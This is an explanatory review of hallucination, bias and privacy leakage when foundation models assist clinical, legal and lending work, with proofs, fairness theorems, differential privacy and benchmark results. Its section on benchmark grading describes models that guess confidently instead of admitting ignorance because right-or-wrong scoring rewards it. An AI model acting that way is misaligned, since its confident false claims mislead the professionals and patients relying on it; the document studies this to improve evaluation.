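# Hallucination, bias and privacy leakage when AI models inform high-stakes professional decisions

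## What the three failures are and how they cause harm

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people adapt or prompt for many tasks. The term comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), whose examples included GPT-3, a text model with 175 billion adjustable numbers. The same model may draft visit notes in a clinic, summarize contracts in a law office and write the first version of a credit memo in a bank, so a flaw in it can appear in all three places.

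Three failures matter most to the professionals who rely on these models and to the people they serve. A model hallucinates when it presents as fact something that is false or that the source it should rely on does not support. It is biased when its output differs systematically between groups of people in ways that the facts of the case do not justify. It leaks private data when it reveals such data from its training examples or from documents a user has just given it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reliability (doing the intended job accurately and consistently) from responsibility (behaving in line with principles such as fairness and privacy). Under this distinction, hallucination is a failure of reliability, while bias and leakage are failures of responsibility, and a very accurate model can still be biased and leak private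 data.

### From training to an answer

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers gather a vast body of text, have the model predict the next word of each passage, and adjust its internal numbers whenever the prediction is off. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is the word that actually comes next. The trained model produces likely continuations. These are often true, but the training rewards likelihood rather than truth, and a likely sentence is most likely to be false on subjects the training text barely covers.

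Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as answers that human raters preferred or a hospital's own discharge letters. It changes the model's tone, its format and how often it refuses requests. It can also adapt a general model to the conventions of one profession.

Retrieval gives a model information without changing its internal numbers. Software searches the web or a private database and pastes the passages it finds into the prompt, so that the answer can draw on the actual statute or patient record.

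A model abstains when it declines to answer or says that it does not know. Developers can encourage abstention through fine-tuning or instructions, but a model that abstains more also answers fewer questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested when several models abstain by asking them short questions about artworks and research papers. The models tended to decline when the item did not exist and to guess when it existed but was obscure. The researchers suspect that an obscure item leaves enough trace in the training data to give a guess a chance of being right, whereas an invented item leaves none. If the same holds for case law, this is a problem for lawyers, because the cases worth asking about are often real but obscure.

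### Hallucination

Whether a statement counts as a hallucination depends on the standard of truth. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. The answer is correct about the real world but wrong according to the passage. The paper therefore calls for every test to specify the reference that determines what is true, which part of it the model can see, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources.

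Most hallucination tests check a model's output against either a supplied document or world knowledge. In an example of the first kind from Liu and colleagues, an article reports that a company missed its revenue forecast, but the model writes in its summary that the company beat it. A model fails the second kind if, with no documents at hand, it names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse.

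Both occur in professional work. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a cardiology clinic's account of its AI scribe (software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note), mentions a draft that included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had described a history of cancer. That line can be checked against the conversation. A lawyer who asks a model for precedents without attaching any has no such source and must check the answer against the law itself. Helsedirektoratet's *Risks in large language models*, guidance from Norway's directorate of health, makes a slightly different distinction, between fabricated claims and real information in the wrong context. It also lists omission as a separate risk, which is sensible for medicine because a note can mislead by what it leaves out, even if everything in it is true.

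A model can make two kinds of error when it cites sources. In a reference failure, the cited source does not exist or the model identifies it wrongly. In a content failure, the source is real but does not say what the model claims. A lawyer can expose an invented case in a minute by looking up its name, but has to read the judgment to find out that a real case does not support the point.

Fan and colleagues measured reference failures and content failures separately in answers to questions about research papers, and a single claim could fail both checks. Without web search, 38.6% of claims from Claude Opus 4.5 failed on the reference and 83.9% on the content. With web search, the figures fell to 7.0% and 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, they fell from 28.1% and 73.8% to 6.4% and 51.6%. These models are about a year old and the questions were deliberately hard, so the effect of search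 is more informative than the levels, which are a poor guide to everyday use now. Search removed most of the bad references, but many claims still cited real papers that did not support them, partly because the models could not open many of the papers, which were PDFs.

### Bias

Suppose a bank asks a model to recommend credit limits. Two applicants have the same income, debts and repayment history, but the model recommends a lower limit for the one whose name suggests a particular ethnic group. A single pair like this could be chance, but the model is biased if the same gap appears across hundreds of pairs.

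Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, distinguish harms of allocation, where a group gets fewer resources or opportunities, from harms of representation, such as stereotypes. A reference letter that praises women for warmth and men for brilliance uses stereotypes even if nobody loses a job because of it. Giving one group a lower credit limit is a harm of allocation, which can occur even when the letter announcing the limit is courteous.

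According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), skewed pretraining text can leave a model with biased assumptions about who is creditworthy or employable, and later training adds the annotators' own ideas of what is professional or risky. The paper cites a finding that models used in hiring can steer speakers of marginalized dialects toward less prestigious jobs.

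The usual measure of bias, the difference between two groups' average scores, can be a poor guide to unequal decisions. Cyberey and colleagues had ten openly downloadable models from 2023 and 2024 score résumés for four jobs, with names that signalled sex and ethnicity, and then simulated an employer who selects only the top few candidates. The difference in average scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with the difference in selection rates. A measure of how often a member of one group outranks a member of the other had a correlation of 0.86.

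Averages can be misleading. Suppose three candidates from group A score 9, 5 and 1, and three from group B score 5 each. Both groups average 5, but an employer who fills one vacancy with the highest scorer will always choose from group A.

Researchers still dispute whether and how language models are biased in such decisions. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how researchers design their audits.

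### Leakage

Training-data leakage occurs when a model's outputs disclose information about particular training examples. If a law firm fine-tunes a model on its old files, a later prompt about a similar dispute might lead the model to reveal how much a former client settled for. Contextual leakage occurs when a model discloses private information from a prompt, a conversation or a connected file. If the firm's assistant can search the whole document system, it may include one client's details in a letter to another, even if it was never trained on client files. Helsedirektoratet gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which can access everything its user can access.

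This difference affects which remedy works. Differential privacy guarantees a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can change the model, but it does not protect a file that the assistant opens while answering.

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, think the field worries too much about word-for-word leakage from pretraining, where the model trains only a few times on an enormous dataset. They consider fine-tuning more dangerous because the datasets are smaller and the model trains on each example repeatedly. That should concern a hospital or law firm, whose own records would be used in fine-tuning. Of the 1,322 AI privacy papers they sorted by topic, 48.4% dealt with training-data leakage and 2.0% with leakage by AI agents that handle a user's files and messages.

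The neglected kind of leakage is a substantial problem in current systems. *InferPriv* (2026) tested five leading models as personal assistants that write to outsiders on a user's behalf. When instructed to protect privacy, three of them (GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) disclosed a private fact outright in under 1% of cases. But a recipient with three guesses could infer the fact from the message in 16% to 25% of cases. For example, a restaurant booking that asks for no alcohol, raw fish or soft cheese can suggest a pregnancy without mentioning it.

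### From an output to a harm

An error in a model's draft harms a patient, client or applicant only after a reviewer misses it and someone acts on it.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a telephone consultation in which the clinician said aloud that an examination would normally come next but was impossible. The AI scribe's note still included a physical-examination section describing the rash. If this had been a live case and the clinician had signed the note, the next reader would have taken that section for observed fact. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes how errors can then spread as later notes copy the earlier one, referrals summarize it, and billing codes and other AI tools draw on it. A wrong dose, for example, can pass from one medication list to the next.

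Some arithmetic helps with the first two links. Take a purely hypothetical hospital group with 1,000 AI-drafted notes a day. Suppose that 2% contain a false statement and that reviewers catch 80% of those. The number that get through is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.02 \times (1 - 0.80) = 4$$

a day, or 1,000 over 250 working days. Changing the inputs moves the result as follows.

| Notes a day | Share with a false statement | Share of these that reviewers catch | Uncaught notes a day |
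|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 80% | 4 |
| 2,000 | 2% | 80% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 80% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 90% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 60% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 5 |

The number of errors that get through depends on the share that reviewers miss, so raising the share they catch from 80% to 90% helps as much as halving the model's error rate. In the last row, the model is twice as accurate, but more errors get through than before because the reviewers have relaxed. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgment or other evidence should have corrected it, makes this a realistic outcome.

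Measured values can be much worse than the hypothetical ones. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at UC Davis Health rated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes in mid-2024 and reported hallucinations in 11.5%. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of them with errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. With a hallucination rate of 11.5% and a catch rate of one third, the formula gives about 77 uncaught notes a day instead of 4. This is not a reliable estimate, since it combines a scribe pilot with a small simulation of a different task, but it shows how much the result depends on the values used.

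The unit of counting needs care too. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. That sounds like the hypothetical 2%, but it is a rate per sentence. If errors fell independently, a note of 20 sentences would contain at least one with probability 1 − 0.9853²⁰, or about 26%. (Errors probably cluster, which would lower the figure.)

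Not every uncaught error causes harm, either. Asgari and colleagues judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect diagnosis or treatment. The UC Davis physicians put 9 of the 41 hallucinations in their study in the two most serious grades. At those rates, one or two of the four uncaught notes would contain a serious error, assuming that reviewers miss serious errors as often as trivial ones.

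### Why the sum does not carry over to bias and leakage

That calculation works for hallucination because someone can compare a single note with the consultation and decide whether it is wrong. Bias usually can't be identified from a single case. If a model recommends approving 700 of 1,000 loan applicants in one group and 640 of 1,000 in another, and the two groups have identical finances, 60 people have lost out. No loan officer can tell which 60, since each refusal looks defensible in its own file. Taylor and colleagues also asked their physicians about bias, one note at a time, and the physicians reported it in 4 of 356 notes. This is weak evidence that bias was absent, because a doctor looking at one patient's note can't see an unequal pattern across patients.

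When a model leaks private information, there may be no reviewer to catch it. A leaked sentence can be true and so pass an accuracy check, and the person who extracts it may be the one who should not have it. The victim may never have used the system. Mireshghallah and Li include bystanders whose details appeared in public data among those at risk. A rate per 1,000 outputs does not capture most of this, because one disclosure to the wrong reader can do lasting damage that a thousand harmless answers do not offset.

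### What different kinds of evidence can show

Because the failures differ, researchers study them in different ways. They can prove mathematically that no model can achieve some combination of goals, provided that the proof's assumptions hold for real systems. In controlled tests, they give many models the same tasks. In a counterfactual audit, for instance, the tester submits the same case several times and changes only a personal attribute such as race, sex or income. This isolates the cause of any difference in the model's answers, but only for the cases the tester chose to write.

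Measuring the reviewer's role requires trials with professionals, which usually have few participants, who know they are being observed. Court records document invented legal authorities that reached a judge. These records can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI without incident or how many errors went unnoticed.

Audits of systems in use reflect daily practice most closely, but their results depend heavily on the auditor's standard. Fox and colleagues examined 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes and found at least one verified failure, counting omissions, in 31.3% of them. When they varied the standard on a sample of the same notes, the share with a failure ranged from 28% to 97%.

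## Mathematical limits on accuracy, fairness and privacy

Researchers have proved limits on hallucination, bias and privacy that hold for every current or future model that meets the proofs' assumptions. Much of the disagreement about these results is over whether real products meet those assumptions.

### Facts that appear only once in training

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that a calibrated language model will state some falsehoods about certain kinds of fact, even if its training text contains none. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance. A language model is calibrated in the paper's sense if the claims it produces with a given frequency occur about that often in real text. Pretraining pushes a model toward calibration because a miscalibrated model predicts the next word less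 well.

A model can predict text well and still produce false statements about arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Predicting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but if a model generates whole sentences like this as often as people do, most of them will be false, because plausible lunches vastly outnumber real ones.

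How often this happens depends on how many such facts the model has never met. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates this from the items that appear exactly once in a sample. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that she saw only that one time. The chance that her next sighting is of a new species is then about 20%. In the same way, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear once, about a fifth of the birthdays in fresh text would be new to the model. A calibrated model gives unfamiliar birthdays roughly that share of its output, but it can't tell which of them are true. Leaving out terms that are tiny for large datasets, the bound is

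$$\text{hallucination rate} \ \ge\ \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration}$$

This holds for at least 99% of possible training sets, on the assumption that no unseen fact is far likelier than the others.

The bound does not explain two kinds of error that matter a great deal to professionals, the typical invented citation and the false line in an AI scribe's visit note. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a pretrained model to invent references, because titles of books and articles usually appear many times, such as on CVs and in indexes. They also found no such reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, because it could check its output against the document.

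### From judging a statement to producing one

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) gave a more general proof that covers prompts and "I don't know" answers. The idea is that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them, so whatever makes recognition hard also causes hallucination.

A hypothetical test contains equal numbers of true and false statements. The true ones are drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training text, and the false ones are picked at random from all the plausible errors. Any language model can classify these statements by marking one as valid if its probability of producing that statement is above 1 divided by the number of possible errors.

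One of the two kinds of mistake the model can make is to mark a false statement as valid. If there are N false statements, each makes up 1/(2N) of the test, but the model produces each one it marks as valid with a probability of more than 1/N. The model therefore produces false statements at least twice as often as it makes this mistake on the test.

Or it may reject true statements because they lie below the line. True statements fill half the test, so doubling the rate of this mistake gives the share of real text that lies below the line. A calibrated model gives the same share of its own output to statements below the line. Few of those can be true, because each is so improbable and the true ones are few. The rest are false. Adding the two cases together gives

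$$\text{error rate} \ \ge\ 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{\text{number of valid statements}}{\text{number of errors}} - \text{miscalibration}$$

where miscalibration is the gap between the model's output and real text in the share that lies above the line.

A model that never saw a person's birthday might spread its guesses evenly over 365 dates. Each date then has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date and misclassifies the half of the test made up of true dates. Its misclassification rate is 1/2 and its miscalibration is zero, so the bound on its error rate is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

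If the model always answers "I don't know", even though the training text always states a date, it makes no errors. This is consistent with the formula because the model's output no longer resembles the training text at all, so miscalibration is 1 and the bound drops below zero.

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues recover the earlier result. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. How close the minimum is to 20% depends on the size of the dataset. With the terms this approximation omits, and zero miscalibration, the guaranteed minimum is 18% for 100 million training examples, 8% for a million and zero for 10,000. So the theorem can give a useful minimum error rate for pretraining on a large part of the web, but not for a model that a clinic fine-tunes on 10,000 of its own records.

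Some errors have other causes. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A related model that spelled the word out before answering got it right, which suggests that the weakness was in the model rather than the data. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, suggests that invented references have a similar cause, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

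### A controlled test

Outsiders cannot count the facts that appear only once in a commercial model's training text. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built small datasets in which they could set the share of such facts.

The first experiments used very simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 rows of film data (actor, co-star, film, director, genre, year) and then generated another 10,000 rows. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a nearly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The rate reached only half the once-seen share, which is consistent with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

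The researchers then deliberately miscalibrated models by counting about 6% of the rows one extra time, which halved hallucination in some cases. The extra weight made the model overconfident about those rows, so it generated uncertain combinations less often.

The same pattern appeared when Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on synthetic biographies. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples tenfold late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about level, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chat models, late repetition raised hallucination, while early repetition lowered it by 8% to 10%. These tests give good support to the direction of the theory, but the 40% figure is a poor guide to how much a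 current model would gain.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to remove errors like these, but Kalai and colleagues think many remain because of how the field grades its models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives a little, but graders following its instructions may score an admission of ignorance below a helpful answer that contains factual errors.

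Under that kind of grading, any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. A leaderboard ranked by accuracy puts o4-mini first. If each right answer added one point and each wrong answer subtracted one, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini −56.2.

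The penalty can be set to match the stakes. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with confidence *c* that answers can expect

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points, which is more than zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and for *t* = 0.9 it is 0.9/0.1 = 9. (The 2025 version misprints the 3 as a 2.)

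| Confidence in the answer | Expected score with no penalty | With a penalty of 3 (*t* = 0.75) | With a penalty of 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

At 80% confidence, a model should answer under the smaller penalty and abstain under the larger one. It can do this only if it is given the penalty, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, as some human exams do.

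They tested this on four leading models of early 2026, using a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule and the penalty for a wrong answer was one point, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and improved the other three models' scores too. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no safeguard, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question.

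It is almost trivial to prove that guessing maximizes a right-or-wrong score. This explains the behaviour of commercial products only if developers select models largely by such scores, which is plausible but not established by the theorem. Professionals also seldom specify a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question, so a model that abstains sensibly when told the stakes may still misjudge them in a law office.

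### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Language models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when they are uncertain, according to *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's web page about later work by Kalai and colleagues. Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, also says that something can be done about hallucination, despite its title. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

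This rebuts the claim of strict impossibility, but that system would have little commercial value. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. In practice, how many useful answers a model must give up to reach a tolerable error rate depends on how well it can distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Search helps by supplying missing facts, but when a search fails, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing.

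### Why fair risk scores can conflict

The best-known limit on fairness emerged from a dispute about COMPAS, software that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups, and both claims were correct.

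Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, set out three conditions that a fair score might meet:

- Of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 30%, about 30% turn out to have the predicted outcome (calibration within groups).
- People who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have it also receive the same average score in both groups.

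They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the outcome is equally common in both groups.

A few lines of algebra show why. Let *p* be the share of a group that has the outcome, *x* the average score of those people and *y* the average score of everyone else. In a calibrated system the group's overall average score must equal *p*, so

$$p = p\,x + (1-p)\,y, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{y}{1-x}$$

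If *x* and *y* are the same for both groups, *p* must be the same too, unless *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which is perfect prediction. This holds however the score is computed, so it applies to a human loan officer as much as to a neural network. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if *p* is nearly the same for both groups or prediction is nearly perfect.

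Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the conflict in terms of yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a lender flags applicants who it thinks will default. Four quantities describe the result. The base rate *p* is the share of applicants who would default. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who would default. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of defaulters whom the lender fails to flag, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of reliable borrowers whom it flags wrongly. They always satisfy

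$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

Suppose a lender screens two groups of 1,000 applicants, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both. In the first group, 50% would default. The lender catches 400 of the 500 defaulters and, since 80% of flags are correct, flags 500 people in all. The other 100 people flagged are among the 500 reliable borrowers, a false positive rate of 20%. In the second group, 20% would default. The lender catches 160 of the 200 defaulters and flags 200 people, including 40 of the 800 reliable borrowers, a false positive rate of 5%. A reliable borrower in the first group is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged, even though 80% of flags are correct in both groups.

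The lender can close this gap only by creating another. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 5% at the same PPV, it would have to miss 80% of that group's defaulters. If it instead catches 80% of those defaulters and flags only 5% of the borrowers who would repay, 94% of flagged borrowers in the first group would default, compared with 80% in the second.

Chouldechova analysed COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. At those rates, if the positive predictive value and false negative rate were the same for both groups, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The equation can't settle the ethical question of which of these three measures it would be worst to leave unequal.

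These theorems apply to a language model used as a risk score, which reads a file and returns a probability or a flag. The outcome must later become known, and its rate must differ between groups. Predicting default or hospital readmission would qualify. Scoring a résumé for "fit" mostly would not, because no later event shows who fitted. The theorems also do not cover stereotypes in a reference letter.

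These limits also do not justify a model that treats identical files differently. If a tester changes only the name on a loan application, the facts relevant to repayment stay the same, so a model can pass the test by ignoring the name. Nor do the limits justify a lender approving two groups at different rates when their finances are identical. Differences in recorded base rates can also come partly from policing, because data on reoffending usually record arrests and police may arrest one group more readily.

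### Why learning rare cases can require memorization

Privacy would be easier to protect if a model could learn general patterns and forget the individuals. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a reason why the most accurate models can't always do that. He measured memorization of a training example by comparing two probabilities:

$$\text{memorization} = \Pr[\text{correct on the example, having trained on it}] - \Pr[\text{correct, having trained without it}]$$

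If a model gives a patient the right diagnosis 95% of the time when trained on her record and 10% of the time when trained without it, the value is 0.85.

Suppose a patient is the only one in a hospital's data with an odd combination of symptoms. Memorizing her diagnosis will help with later patients if she belongs to a small group whose other members have yet to come to the hospital, but it will help nobody else if she is a one-off. A single example isn't enough to determine which is true, so a learner has to memorize both kinds of example to get the best possible accuracy.

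How much this matters depends on how much of the data is rare. Feldman considered 50,000 samples drawn from 50,000 kinds of example, where the frequency of the *i*-th most common kind is proportional to 1/*i*, a pattern often found in text. About 17% of the samples are then the only ones of their kind. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner, which is about 15% with ten possible labels.

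Limiting how much a model memorizes reduces its accuracy more for some groups than for others. Feldman compared two groups with equally varied cases, one with 50,000 examples in the data and the other with 10,000. Halving the permitted memorization added about 1.5 percentage points of error for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller. A hospital that limits memorization to protect its patients' privacy may therefore introduce bias by making its model less accurate, particularly for minorities.

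Later experiments have broadly supported the theory. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to check it on language tasks, and *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare cases also help a model combine what it has learned. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theoretical settings extend to more typical datasets. Feldman also proved only that a classifier may need to memorize *labels*, such as a diagnosis, and not that a chatbot needs to be able to recite the record, which is the leak a law firm fears.

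### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits memorization directly. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let *M* be a training procedure that includes some randomness. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

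In differential privacy, the privacy budget ε limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any behavior of the trained model. δ is an allowance for that limit failing, and is often close to zero. The limit grows exponentially with ε, so budgets that look similar can give very different protection.

| Privacy budget ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Ceiling for an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 without the record | Ceiling on an observer's confidence that the record was used, starting from 50% |
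|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.07% | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 30% | 99.97% |
| 16 | 8.9 million | no limit | over 99.9999% |

The figures assume that δ is zero. At ε = 2, a patient's joining the dataset makes any embarrassing output at most 7.4 times as likely. At ε = 16, the formal guarantee provides almost no protection. Actual leakage may be far below these limits, but only testing the model can show that.

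The proven loss of accuracy also shrinks as ε grows. If a rare example could have any of ten labels with equal probability, Feldman's theorem caps the model's chance of fitting it at *e*^ε/10. The cap is 27% at ε = 1 and 74% at ε = 2. At ε = 8 it is far above 100%, so it no longer restricts the model.

In a more abstract setting, Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, asked whether privacy rules out valid output altogether. Their learner sees one example after another from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new, valid strings. They proved that a private learner can always do this if the candidate languages can be listed one by one, although in the general case no fixed number of examples is guaranteed to be enough. With *k* candidates, the number of extra examples needed for privacy can grow in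 proportion to *k*/ε, so halving the privacy budget ε doubles it. Ramesh and Pruthi (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that real models trained with differential privacy hallucinate more.

### The rare example

The hallucination and privacy results both depend on examples that appear only once in the training data. If the only record of a rare drug reaction is one patient's file, a model may invent an answer about the reaction unless it memorizes the file, in which case it may leak the patient's information. Repeating examples reduced hallucination in Miao and Kearns's tests, but Mireshghallah and Li consider fine-tuning on private records dangerous because it repeats them. A hospital can avoid part of this conflict by keeping the file out of training and letting the model retrieve it when an authorized doctor asks, although this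 replaces the risk of training-data leakage with a risk of contextual leakage.

None of these proofs yields an error rate for a product. To calculate one from the hallucination bound, a buyer would need to know the share of facts in the relevant field that appear only once in the training data, and how miscalibrated the model is after its later training. Vendors rarely publish either. Even then, the result would be a minimum for one kind of error, before any search, abstention or human review. A low minimum doesn't mean errors will be rare. The bound is close to zero for references to books and articles, yet invented references have been among the most prominent hallucinations.

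## Tests of false statements in law, medicine and general knowledge

No proof gives an error rate for a particular model, so researchers have to set questions and check the answers. Published error rates range from under 2% to over 90%. Differences in model quality explain some of that range, but much of it comes from which questions the testers asked and how they counted errors.

### Checking claims against the sources they cite

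HalluHard, the test by Fan and colleagues, checks each citation against the full text of its source. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. In one legal question, a mechanic on trial for assaulting a nurse wants a witness to testify that, the night before the alleged crime, the mechanic talked about leaving to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The model has to say whether the testimony is admissible. A second language model then plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

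Another model extracts the claims with citations, and the researchers sample five from each answer. For each claim, the checking software searches the web up to five times, opens promising pages and PDFs in full, and passes the most relevant text (at most about 1,500 words) to a judge, GPT-5-mini. The judge checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The SimpleQA paper is real, but it says the answers should not change over time.

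To limit the cost, the researchers scored only 100 questions in each subject other than coding, or at most 100 × 3 × 5 = 1,500 claims per model and subject. Coding answers seldom cite anything, so the judge assesses each answer as a whole and fails it if it calls even one function that does not exist.

These are the hallucination rates, in percent, for the two models that the researchers tested both with and without web search:

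| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average for Opus 4.5 and cut it by under a third for GPT-5.2-thinking. On legal questions, GPT-5.2-thinking's rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6% with search. With about 1,500 claims in each condition, that rise is small enough to be chance, so search probably made no difference there. The paper does not explain why, but one possibility is that many of the legal questions come from bar exams and test well-known rules, which the model can state about as accurately without a search.

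By the failure rates given earlier for research questions, reference failures fell by 82% for Opus 4.5 and 77% for GPT-5.2-thinking, while content failures fell by 65% and 30%. Content failures still fell by at least as many percentage points (54 and 22, against 32 and 22 for references) because they were more common to begin with.

Claude cited encyclopedic sources more often, while GPT more often found research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open. Fan and colleagues think this explains much of the gap in content failures. If so, part of Claude's advantage came from citing sources that the models could open more easily, and a lawyer or doctor may still want the original source.

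On law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate also tended to rise with each answer in a conversation, partly because models reused their own incorrect citations. GPT-5.2 without reasoning later repeated 34 of the 166 incorrect references in its first answers, and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256. On coding, the rate tended to fall, probably because the follow-up questions narrowed to a specific fix.

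More reasoning did not reliably lower hallucination rates. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Models that reason longer tend to write longer answers with more sources, which gives them more opportunities to be wrong.

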